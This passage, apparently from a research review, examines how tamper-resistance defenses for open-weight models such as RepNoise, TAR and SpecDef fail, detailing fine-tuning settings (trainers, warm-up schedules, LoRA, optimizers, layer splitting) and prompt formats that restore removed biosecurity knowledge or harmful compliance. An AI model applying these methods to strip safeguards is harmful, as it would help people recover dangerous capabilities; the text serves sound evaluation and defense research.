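The developers of RepNoise and TAR had written their own trainers. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's SFT Trainer, a standard program for supervised fine-tuning. Attacks on RepNoise became more successful and more consistent, and the defended model ended up about as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became generally more stable and more successful. The team saw the same tendency when testing the attacked models on chemical security and cybersecurity questions.

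Their paper's main text describes the two sets of RepNoise tests as "differing solely in the fine-tuning trainer employed", but the appendix lists at least two other changes, to the loss and to how the model generated its answers.

The new code corrected a mistake in the loss by counting only the answer. Trainers normally exclude padding, the filler added to shorter examples, from the loss. The RepNoise developers' code hid the padding from the model's attention but left it in the loss, along with the question. If a question has 20 tokens, its answer has 60 and the padding has 120, the answer makes up only 30% of the tokens that the loss averages over. The rest of the training signal goes towards predicting the attacker's own questions and, until the model has learned the pattern, the padding.

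This mistake probably made the developers' attacks weaker than they intended. But it can't fully explain why the defense seemed to work, because training with the same faulty code still raised the undefended model's score to between 0.47 and 0.74. The mistake may have mattered more for the defended model, if that model needed a cleaner training signal to recover.

The other change affected the test after the attack. The developers' code used greedy decoding, while the new code sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and only from the most probable tokens that together made up 60% of the probability. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Sampling can turn a refusal into compliance, so in principle it could raise the harmfulness score even if the weights were the same.

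Sampling probably doesn't explain much of the gap. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on models without special defenses. The higher temperature made the fine-tuned Llama models slightly more harmful on average and had no visible effect on the Mistral models. A RepNoise model could be more sensitive, but the effect would have to be far larger to raise a score from around 0.1 to around 0.7.

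The new trainer may have introduced other, unreported differences. For example, the Hugging Face trainer clips large gradients by default, while a custom training loop does so only if someone adds that step. The reported batch sizes also differ. The RepNoise paper describes batches of 8, but Qi, Wei and colleagues list batches of 4 and attribute that setting to the official code. Halving the batch size would double the number of updates in one pass through the data. Since the official code reproduced the published scores with shuffling off, this discrepancy probably didn't affect the comparison much.

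The TAR comparison comes closer to changing only the training code. Like the developers, the team computed the loss on every token except padding, but they had to specify the learning-rate schedules through different software. For the attack with a 30-step warm-up, the official code used an option called "linear" and the new code used one called "constant with warmup", though the team describes both as a linear rise followed by a constant rate.

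The RepNoise comparison shows that a standard attack succeeds, but not why. To understand or repair RepNoise, a researcher would need to change the loss, the decoding and the trainer one at a time. Judging its security is simpler, because an attacker is free to use standard software with a correct loss, and may well do so without thinking about it. The attack also doesn't need the new trainer, since at the two higher learning rates the developers' own code broke RepNoise when only the order of the data changed.

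### Test questions that the model had already seen

Qi, Wei and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test set used by Rosati and colleagues also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it, even though the test questions came from the part of BeaverTails reserved for testing. The overlap probably arose because BeaverTails often includes the same question several times, with different answers and safety labels.

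This overlap could bias the result in either direction. The defender had trained the model on most of the test questions, which should make the defense look better. But the attacker had trained it on them too, and a model trained on a harmful answer to a question should be more likely to give one in the test. The two effects could partly cancel out.

The repeated entries could also have conflicting labels, because people sometimes disagree about whether an answer is safe. The RepNoise code used each label separately instead of taking a majority vote, so the "harmful" set may have included some answers that most of the labelers considered safe.

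To check whether these faults affected their conclusion, Qi, Wei and colleagues built new attack and test sets from BeaverTails. They removed everything the defense had trained on and kept only examples a majority had labeled unsafe. When a question appeared more than once, they kept the answer the classifier scored as most harmful. This left 4,986 examples for the attack. They tested on 699 questions from a separate BeaverTails evaluation set, none of which appeared in the training or attack data.

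With the Hugging Face trainer, attacks using 1,000 or all 4,986 of these examples left no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one, so the attack didn't need the overlap to work. The new attack data may have been somewhat stronger than the old, because of the preference for the most harmful answers. Still, it came from the same collection of questions and answers as the defense's training data, and RepNoise had seemed to resist this kind of attack best.

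### How much the seed matters in ordinary fine-tuning

Fraser and colleagues measured this variation in models without a special defense, which matters because the results would reveal little about defenses in particular if any fine-tuned model varied this much. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions, with the safety-related examples removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds. Each run made five passes through 14,624 examples, and they saved a checkpoint after each pass. They scored each model by the share of 440 unsafe instructions that it carried out.

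Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, whatever the seed. Among many comparisons between seeds, the largest gap was in the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, where one seed gave a score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82, a difference of about 40 instructions out of 440. The typical gap was smaller.

Some of this variation came from testing rather than training. When the researchers tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, its score varied, usually more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model rebuked the user for requesting insults about foreign students in one attempt and supplied them in another. At a temperature of 0 this variation disappears, so the remaining differences between models came from the training seed.

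The study is a limited baseline because it is uncertain how much refusal training its two models had to begin with. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the pretrained versions. The researchers also used LoRA on compressed weights, with harmless data, whereas the attacks on RepNoise used harmful data.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. Five models trained on Alpaca with different seeds were safer on average than the original, though their scores varied widely. OpenAI's log showed that the company checked each new model against its usage policies, and the researchers suspected that it had also added its own safety measures. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning alone. Because each Alpaca model cost $17.42 and each Dolly model $37.95, they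 repeated the training with several seeds only for Alpaca.

Cost still limits this kind of testing. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for training models to be both safe and helpful, reports that its developers could not afford to retrain every model with several seeds. Instead, they generated five sets of answers from each of two of their seven trained models, and the harmlessness results barely changed. They acknowledge that this measures only the randomness in generating answers and is no substitute for training with several seeds. This check would have missed the RepNoise and TAR failures, because those came from differences in the weights that each training run produced.

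Running more seeds does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of benchmark and evaluator. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared several safety benchmarks and several automatic evaluators, and found that changing either could change the conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning. If the same evaluator scores five seeds, the scores can be close together and still all be affected by that evaluator's errors.

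Even so, the variation in ordinary fine-tuning looks small compared with that in the two defended models. The largest gap Fraser and colleagues found was 0.09. For RepNoise at the higher learning rates, the five runs ranged from about 0.1 or lower to nearly the undefended model's score of around 0.7. Results for two of the TAR attacks ranged from roughly 25% to over 60%. The models, data and measures differ, so the exact ratio means little. But every run weakened the safeguard in the ordinary models, with the seed affecting only how much, whereas whether the attack worked at all on the defended models could depend on the seed.

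## Why can a different learning-rate schedule defeat a defense?

When the data was reshuffled, the same attack on TAR succeeded on some seeds and failed on others. Qi, Wei and colleagues then made the attack succeed much more consistently by changing only the learning-rate schedule. They raised the rate more slowly at the start and lowered it towards the end. They suspect that TAR works largely because ordinary attacks become unstable in their first few steps. Later experiments by another group partly support this explanation, but also suggest that TAR slows down attackers whose training is stable.

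### Two schedules with the same peak

The older attack is the developers' 1,000-step attack with a 30-step warm-up, which the team had already rerun with reshuffled data. The new attack kept everything except the schedule, including the peak learning rate of 0.00002. At step t the older attack's learning rate is

η(t) = 0.00002 × min(t/30, 1).

The new attack took 100 steps to reach the same peak and then followed half a cosine wave down to zero:

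η(t) = 0.00002 × t/100, for t up to 100

η(t) = 0.00002 × ½[1 + cos(π(t − 100)/900)], for t from 100 to 1,000.

The table gives the rates in millionths, with a schedule that has no warm-up for comparison.

| Step | No warm-up, constant | 30-step warm-up, constant | 100-step warm-up, cosine decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
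| 550 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With the developers' own code, the new attack was much more stable than the older one and consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Switching to the Hugging Face trainer improved the attack further. The new schedule also helped on chemical security and cybersecurity questions.

The new attack was more successful even though its learning rates, added up over all 1,000 steps, came to about half the older schedule's total (0.0100 compared with 0.0197). It also used no more compute. The team estimated about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations for each attack, since a schedule only changes the number that multiplies each update.

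### Large gradients in the first steps

Qi, Wei and colleagues plotted the loss during three attacks on TAR: one with no warm-up, the older one with 30 warm-up steps, and one with the new schedule. In the first two, the loss rose sharply within a few steps, on a plot whose axis runs to 50. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would have a loss of about 11.8, so a loss much above that means the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, also became extremely large at the start, on an axis that runs to 2,500. With the new schedule, most of the surge in the loss disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly towards zero.

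The team suspects that the large gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which damage the model before it can relearn anything. A longer warm-up prevents this damage by making the early updates smaller.

This account needs some care, because the attacks used AdamW. With the basic update rule, a gradient 1,000 times larger moves the weights 1,000 times further. Adam instead divides the running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of the running average of their squares. On the first step both averages contain a single gradient g, so after Adam's standard correction for the short history the update is

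learning rate × g/√(g²) = ± learning rate.

In the first update, every weight therefore moves by about 0.00002 without warm-up and 0.0000002 with the 100-step warm-up. The size of this update depends on the schedule, not on the size of the gradient.

The schedule can't affect the very first gradient either, because the trainer computes it before changing any weights. If a longer warm-up prevents the explosion, the early updates must be producing much of it. Plausibly, TAR leaves the model next to a very steep region of the loss, and full-sized first steps carry it into that region. TAR's training could well have put the model there, because it rewarded starting weights from which the attacker's loss stayed high, and none of its simulated attacks used a warm-up.

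Adam's running averages could also explain how a brief explosion causes a long delay. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1,000 on one early step and 1 on every later step. Adam's running average of squared gradients usually keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. At step 500, the single large gradient still dominates that average, and the weight moves about 40 times more slowly than it would have without the explosion. This is a calculation about the optimizer, not a measurement on TAR, but it would fit the plateau of about 500 steps that TAR's developers saw in their reshuffled runs.

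If this explanation is right, gradient clipping would also matter, because capping the norm at 1, a common limit, would keep an early gradient of 2,000 from dominating the average in this way. The clipping in the Hugging Face trainer may be part of why attacks on TAR became more stable with that trainer.

### What the comparison leaves open

The new schedule changed the warm-up and the decay together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Separating them would require two more attacks, one with a 100-step warm-up and a constant rate, and one with a 30-step warm-up and cosine decay. Running each with five seeds would take under seven hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier.

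In the loss curves, the surge comes in the first few steps and the decay begins only after step 100, so the longer warm-up must have prevented the surge. But the decay could still have helped make the final accuracy more consistent. Smaller updates near the end usually leave a model less dependent on the last few batches, which would reduce variation between seeds even if the early surge didn't matter.

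Qi, Wei and colleagues state their explanation more cautiously in the main text than in an appendix. In the main text they write "We suspect" when they connect the large gradients to the damage, and they say that TAR's effectiveness "may rely" on unstable early training. In the appendix they call the gradient explosion "the key reason" why TAR hinders fine-tuning. The evidence supports the more cautious wording, because they observed the explosion and the failure together but did not vary one while holding the other fixed.

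The small number of runs is another limitation. If an older attack succeeded in three of five runs and a new one in all five, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the new attack's favor about 22% of the time, given eight successes in total. The loss curves and the similar results with a second trainer make the difference between the schedules more convincing than such a count alone would.

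More broadly, an attack with a long warm-up may succeed because TAR was trained against full fine-tuning with no warm-up, and so wasn't trained against this kind of attack. This is compatible with the explanation that TAR depends on early instability, since training only against attacks without a warm-up might be what created that dependence. A defender could test this by adding warm-up attacks to TAR's simulations. If the new version resisted them, and the loss no longer surged in the first few steps, it would be resisting in some other way.

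### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The choice of which weights to train affected TAR as much as the schedule did. Qi, Wei and colleagues compared two of the developers' attacks, one using full fine-tuning and the other using LoRA. Both had the same data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and neither used warm-up. The developers had already reported that LoRA largely broke the safeguard, and the re-test confirmed it. The LoRA attack also used about 20% less compute, an estimated 7.1 × 10¹⁷ operations compared with 8.9 × 10¹⁷.

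LoRA may defeat TAR, despite training so few numbers, because it starts more gently than full fine-tuning. This would fit the idea that TAR depends on early instability. LoRA adds the product BA of two small matrices to a weight matrix W, where B normally starts at zero and A at small random values. After the first Adam update, each entry of B is about plus or minus the learning rate, and the change to W is B multiplied by the small numbers in A. For a matrix 4,096 wide, an inner dimension of 16 and a common way of choosing A, this update changes a typical weight by only about one thirtieth as much as full fine-tuning would at the same learning rate. LoRA may therefore have a warm-up built in. Nobody has established that this is why it defeats TAR, and the simpler explanation that TAR never simulated LoRA attacks also fits.

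Reporting an average made the weakness hard to see. Only two of the 28 attacks in the original TAR paper used LoRA. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and the other two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, which looks like almost complete resistance. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes, and 20 of the 28 were variations of the same fine-tuning approach on one dataset.

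*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT master's thesis (Zhang, 2025), provides further evidence that TAR's resistance is unpredictable. Zhang tested TAR against full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the family of methods that includes LoRA). Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without such a safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from some initializations and fail from others.

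### A precedent in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers encountered a similar problem several years earlier. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. The attacker finds these changes by following a gradient, this time of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. In a 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner argued that some defenses only made this gradient useless, so the attacker's search failed even though small changes could still fool the classifier. Carlini also helped re-test TAR.

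Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change in a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the picture. The system may still be vulnerable, because an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, and then check whether the resulting picture fools the full system with rounding included.

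TAR's early explosions may work similarly. If so, fine-tuning can still reach weights that restore the dangerous knowledge, but a standard attack misses them because its first steps go badly. Low accuracy after a failed attack would then reflect the attacker's choice of schedule and wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone.

The comparison is imperfect because a picture that fools the classifier defeats the defense completely, however long the search took, while a defense against fine-tuning can have some value even if it only makes the attack take more resources. A defense that an attacker can overcome by changing the schedule lacks even that value, since the new schedule takes no extra resources.

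Gradients can also be unhelpful because they are noisy. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this noise on a range of defended models by using larger batches and combining the gradients of several batches before each update. This made little difference for most of the defenses. The exception was Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of its original training data. It resisted the usual attack at a learning rate of 0.00001 but exceeded 60% on the biosecurity test after about 200 steps with the combined batches. Combining batches also meant that each update used many more examples, so the model may have recovered because it trained on more data, not because the gradients were less noisy.

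### TAR under stable training

The same paper usefully tests the instability explanation, because all its standard attacks used both a warm-up and gradient clipping. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned defended models on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio and tested them on another 255. Each attack ran for at most 510 steps with batches of 6, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 10% of the steps. The table gives the average number of steps, over three seeds, that a model needed to exceed 60% accuracy, or its final accuracy if it never exceeded 60%.

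| Model | Accuracy before attack | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | 56% at end | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% at end | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% at end | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning barely weakened TAR in 510 steps. A tester who tried only that rate would have concluded that the defense worked, but at five times that rate it failed after 126 steps. At the two highest rates it failed after 66 steps on average, soon after the warm-up ended at step 51.

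Attacks on TAR still took longer than attacks on the other models. At each of the four higher learning rates, they took about three times as many steps as attacks on ELM, even though ELM started from a lower accuracy. TAR seems to do more than destabilize early training, because some of its resistance remained when the attacks included the usual protections against instability. But the remaining delay was small, since 126 steps at a batch size of 6 use 756 examples.

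These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier attacks on TAR. The earlier attackers trained on biology texts, while these attackers trained on questions from the same benchmark as the test. Training on such questions can teach a model their format and patterns in the answer options as well as the biology. The 60% target was also higher than the undefended model's starting accuracy, so reaching it required more than restoring what the defense had suppressed. With 255 questions, the sampling error near 60% is about 3 points, so stopping an attack the first time it reaches 60% slightly understates how long it took to succeed.

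Attacks with other optimizers suggest that instability is still part of TAR's defense. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried three optimizers that take some account of the shape of the loss. With AdaHessian, every attack on TAR ruined the model and left its accuracy between 25% and 28%, while attacks on the other five defended models generally reached about 60%. With Sophia, the attack on TAR reached 62% after an average of 86 steps at the lowest learning rate tested. With Muon, attacks on TAR never exceeded 30%, but the undefended model also learned slowly. TAR therefore seems unusually easy to destabilize, but an attacker can avoid the problem by choosing a different optimizer.

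### The limits of slowing an attacker down

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also developed a theory of defenses that work by slowing fine-tuning. The theory centers on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. High curvature in one direction limits the learning rate for every direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, with the loss

½(100a² + b²).

The gradient is 100*a* for the first weight and *b* for the second. With a learning rate above 0.02, *a* overshoots by more at each step and training diverges. At a safe rate of 0.01, *a* reaches its target in one step, but *b* shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the 100 becomes 10,000, the safe rate falls to 0.0001 and *b* takes about 46,000 steps.

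The researchers consider three ways for a defender to slow an attacker. The first is to trap training in a bad local minimum, a low point in the loss that is still far above the best available. Such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find, and random noise in training can carry a model out of them. The second is to move the weights far from the harmful ones, but a pretrained model already lies close to the weights for most tasks, and methods that try to increase the distance have worked poorly. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss.

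SpecDef rewrites some of a model's weight matrices without changing its output. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 using one weight can instead multiply it by 0.001 and then by 2,000. The output is the same, but the error is 2,000 times more sensitive to the first number than it was to the original weight, and the curvature is 2,000² = 4 million times higher. The highest stable learning rate for basic gradient descent therefore falls from 2 to 0.0000005. In the SpecDef paper's biosecurity tests, attacks with rates below 0.000001 never reached the target in 510 steps, so an attacker restricted to such a rate would fail.

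SpecDef increases how much a matrix stretches its input in the directions it already stretches most. In one test, it multiplied the stretching by 10,000 in 25 such directions in each of five layers. Every attack, at all five learning rates, then ruined the model. The defense itself changed the model's MMLU score by at most 0.6 points, even with far larger multipliers. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to publish a model's weights.

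The defense also offers no protection against an attacker who recognizes it. In the one-weight example, the attacker can multiply 0.001 by 2,000 to get the original 2 back. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a more general result. If a defender has raised the largest stretching factor in any layer to M, an attacker can split each layer into k layers and bring the largest factor down to the kth root of M. Splitting each layer into three, for example, reduces a factor of 1 million to 100. The model grows in proportion to k, so the attack requires more resources but remains feasible. In a test on a small model, undoing the defense required about four times as many parameters when the multiplier was 100,000, and about ten times as many when it was 10 million.

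Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, the proof shows that defenses that raise curvature through the weights cannot provide lasting security. It doesn't obviously cover TAR or RepNoise. When the group measured the weight matrices of existing defended models, the stretching factors were close to those of the original Llama model and never exceeded about 15. Parts of the paper describe the result as applying to any defense that only slows training, but according to its appendix, the theory does not rule out these earlier methods as a class.

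The group proposes nearly the opposite explanation for those methods, which is that they may make the loss unusually flat in the directions that matter for harmful training, so an ordinary learning rate makes little progress. To test this, the researchers used SpecDef as an attack, with a multiplier of only 10 in 20 layers. RepNoise had survived 510 steps without this attack but failed after 26 with it. TAR had reached 30% accuracy after 510 steps without the attack and reached an average of 51% after 70 steps with it, though at least one run ruined the model.

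This test doesn't distinguish a flat loss from a learning rate that was too low. After the same change, the undefended model also learned five times faster, in 20 steps instead of 100, and raising the learning rate was enough to defeat the same defenses (see the table above). Flatness alone also doesn't easily explain TAR's explosive early gradients. A loss that is steep in some directions and flat in others could produce both effects, because a high learning rate would be unstable in the steep directions and a low one would make little progress in the flat ones. A long warm-up might then help if it lets the model move gradually away from the steepest region before the rate peaks.

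### Settings that help to keep a safeguard

The learning rate also affects how quickly an ordinary model loses its safeguard. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended Llama model on harmful answers from BeaverTails until a classifier judged more than 60% of its responses harmful. This took 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 and 293 steps at 0.000001. But a low rate slows all learning, so it helps someone adapting the model for legitimate work only if the model can learn the new task with fewer or smaller updates than it takes to remove the safeguard.

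Two other papers try to separate the two kinds of learning by changing what the trainer optimizes. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradient for a new task often points against the gradient that preserves safety, and that a single safety example is enough to estimate the safety gradient. A trainer could use that estimate to avoid updates that weaken the safeguard. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead limits how often fine-tuning may make the model less safe. Most methods add a safety term to the loss and minimize the average, which can hide serious failures on a few prompts. The constrained method produced fewer of these failures than the standard ones while improving performance on the new task.

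Like other methods that intervene during fine-tuning, both help only if whoever runs it wants to keep the safeguard.

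## Can the prompt format make a defense look stronger than it is?

TAR's developers released two biosecurity models, and the older one had a weakness that appeared without any fine-tuning. It scored 24.0% on WMDP-Bio with the standard prompt, about what guessing would give, but 39.8% when Qi, Wei and colleagues put one extra token in front of the same questions.

In a durability test, the tester chooses a prompt format for the fine-tuning examples and one for the questions that measure the result. The fine-tuning format affects the model's weights, and the resulting harmful behavior may appear mainly when the test uses a similar format. The test format doesn't change the weights, but it can change how much of the model's knowledge or harmfulness shows up in the score.

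### Reading a letter or reading a reply

Suppose a tester gives a model a harmless question about which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) helium. In the standard WMDP format, the prompt has a line introducing multiple-choice questions about biology, then the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". The tester looks at the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and counts the most probable as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This method takes little compute, involves no random sampling, and always yields an answer.

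Ranking the answer letters by their probability as the next token works well when the model is about to write a letter. But a chat template marks the question as a user's message and the next token as the start of a reply, and chat models tend to reply in sentences. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.95 as its first token, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.003. The model would almost never start with either letter, and would go on to write "The correct answer is B", but the tester records A, which is wrong.

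The alternative is to let the model write its whole reply and then find the answer in it. Qi, Wei and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they gave GPT-4o each question and reply and had it output the letter the model had chosen, or E if the reply contained no answer. Second, they used a simple text search to find the answer in replies containing the phrase "The correct answer is", and had people read the rest. Both methods counted E as wrong.

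GPT-4o is given the question and may be able to answer it correctly, so it could treat a vague reply as more correct than it is. This is unlikely to explain the team's findings, because the human readers got similar results.

### One model in four formats

The extra token was the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, which marks the start of a text. The standard WMDP setup in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, leaves it out. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran the questions with and without the token, and with and without Llama-3's chat template. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent, based on how the model ranked the four answer letters.

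| Prompt format | Undefended Llama | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question (standard) | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Plain question with BOS token | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat template, no BOS token | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Chat template with BOS token | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

Adding the BOS token alone raised the first TAR model's score by 15.8 points. Sampling error can't explain the gain, since it is only about 1.4 points at this level. The model received no further training between the two tests, so it must already have had at least some of the knowledge when it scored no better than random guessing on the standard test.

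The undefended model's scores also moved. The chat template cut its accuracy from 71.1% to 56.5%, and adding the BOS token as well cut it to 50.2%. With this formatting, the model was probably about to write a sentence, so the ranking of the answer letters no longer reflected the answer it would have given. The formatting is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of biology.

This makes raw scores from different formats hard to compare. A score of 35.4% is far below 71.1%, but the undefended model reached only 50.2% in the format that produced the 35.4%. One way to adjust is to subtract the 25% that guessing would give from both models' scores, then calculate what share of the undefended model's remaining accuracy the defended model kept. The first TAR model kept none of it in the standard format, 31% with the BOS token, and 41% with both the token and the chat template.

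The first TAR model scored above 45% whether GPT-4o or people read its answers from full replies. That test used the chat template and the BOS token. Ranking the answer letters in that same format gave 35.4%, so about 10 points of the rise came from reading full replies and the rest from the prompt. The team didn't report the undefended model's score on full replies. If it is close to the 71% from the standard test, the TAR model again has a little over two fifths of the undefended model's accuracy above chance.

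Chat software normally adds the template and the BOS token automatically, so an ordinary user would have used the first TAR model in a format where it did better than the published test suggested.

### The developers' corrected model

TAR's developers attributed this to the first model's retain set, the supposedly harmless texts on which TAR preserves the model's behavior. They found that many biology texts had got into it, so one part of the training rewarded the model for staying good at biology while another part was meant to remove that knowledge. They took these texts out, trained again, and released the result as a second model.

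The table supports their reply. The second model scored between 24.3% and 28.1% in all four formats, and reading its full responses did not raise its score much either. Its 28.1% in the standard format is slightly more than chance would usually give, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model has any knowledge left, because a model that always picked one letter would score whatever share of the correct answers had that letter.

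The stray biology texts might also explain why the format mattered so much for the first model. The retain set included a filtered version of Magpie-Pro, a collection of chats written by a language model. If much of the stray biology was in those chats, the training would have rewarded the model for answering biology questions in a chat and for failing on plain biology text. This is a guess, since Qi, Wei and colleagues did not trace the effect to any part of the data.

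The first model's failure seems to have come from a mistake in the data rather than from the TAR method itself. Still, the standard test had given that model a perfect result, and the developers relied on that test in their evaluation. The second model's steady scores don't show that its safeguard is durable, because fine-tuning brought this same model back above 60%. Whether the knowledge was ever removed is a separate question, which depends on what kind of fine-tuning can restore it.

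### What the second model got wrong

The team tested the second model on ordinary biology using 100 harmless questions that GPT-4o wrote and the team checked by hand. The model often answered with nonsense. When asked "What is microbiology?", it replied with a string of programming terms mixed with scraps of Korean and Thai. When asked to define enzymes, it produced similar fragments and then repeated "1." over and over.

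The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is for a language model to predict. They used GPT-2, a much older model. A perplexity of 16 means roughly that predicting each token was as hard for GPT-2 as choosing among 16 equally likely ones. In the standard format, the undefended model's replies had a perplexity of 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. Adding the BOS token raised the second TAR model's perplexity to 91.6, while the undefended model's fell slightly to 3.4.

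Perplexity is a crude measure of quality because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well. With the chat template but no BOS token, the first TAR model's replies had a perplexity of 2.4, compared with 5.8 for the undefended model, but this doesn't show that its answers were better. High perplexity is a more reliable sign of poor quality, and the sample replies strongly support that reading here.

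The problems extended well beyond biology. The next table covers arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH), programming (HumanEval), truthful answers to questions (TruthfulQA) and conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of 10). The last two rows give the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so lower is better. For the undefended model and the first TAR model, each figure comes from whichever BOS setting produced the better result.

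| Test | Undefended Llama | First TAR model | Second, no BOS token | Second, with BOS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| BBH | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 0.2 |
| HumanEval | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| MT-Bench | 6.8 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 | 21.8 |

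The GSM8K score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. This damage outside biology seems to come from TAR itself. The corrected data didn't cause it, because the first TAR model had scored only 1.5%, and the second did rather better than the first on reasoning and programming. The correction did make the garbling of biology worse.

Adding or removing the BOS token changed the undefended model's scores by at most about 6 points on any of these tests. The second TAR model solved a fifth of the programming tasks without the token and none with it, but it needs the token to hold a passable conversation. No single setting gives the best score in every row, so someone using the model for several purposes would have to keep switching.

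The defense also weakened refusals. TAR's biosecurity version was supposed to remove knowledge without otherwise changing the model, but the second model fulfilled at least 18.8% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 4.3% for the original. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its earlier refusal training, as often happens during ordinary fine-tuning.

### How a damaged model can pass for a safe one

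MMLU fell by only about 11 points while GSM8K collapsed, probably in large part because the team scored the two tests differently. For MMLU, they ranked the four answer letters, so the model only had to get one token right. For GSM8K, the model had to write out a solution and put the final number after a set marker. In one sample, the second model's solution began sensibly, with a name and a number from the problem, but turned into gibberish within a few words. Letter ranking can't detect this because it doesn't test what the model would write next.

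The same method can therefore underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. It failed to detect knowledge in the first TAR model, and it made both models look more usable than they were. TAR's developers had reported the loss of general ability mainly through MMLU scores, which make the loss look serious but not ruinous.

Reading full replies has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. If half of its replies turn to gibberish before they reach an answer, and the tester counts those as wrong, the score drops to 35%. That looks like a large loss of knowledge, even though the model knows as much as before. A model that produced only gibberish would score 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the share of replies without an answer is worth reporting next to the accuracy.

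It is hard to tell whether the second TAR model lacks dangerous knowledge specifically or is damaged more broadly. Its 55% on MMLU shows that it can still answer multiple-choice questions in many subjects, so its chance-level score on WMDP-Bio isn't simply a failure to handle the format. But if the model can't explain what microbiology is, its low score on questions about viruses may reflect a breakdown across all of biology. Testing it on harmless biology questions in the same multiple-choice format would help to separate the two explanations. If it failed those as well, its WMDP-Bio score would be weak evidence about dangerous knowledge in particular.

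A model that produces gibberish is safe from misuse, whatever the cause, as long as nobody alters it. But a defense for open-weight models has to hold after fine-tuning, which can repair a damaged model.

### When fine-tuning and testing use different formats

The format of the fine-tuning data matters too, and researchers first noticed this in models without special defenses. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied how developers can adapt a chat model for harmless work and keep it safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, making six passes through the data with each of three seeds. They asked it 400 harmful questions, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies rated 5, the most harmful. Each column is a test format. The "Alpaca" format adds introductory wording and headings inside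 the chat template, and the "safety prompt" is Meta's recommended instruction to be helpful but safe.

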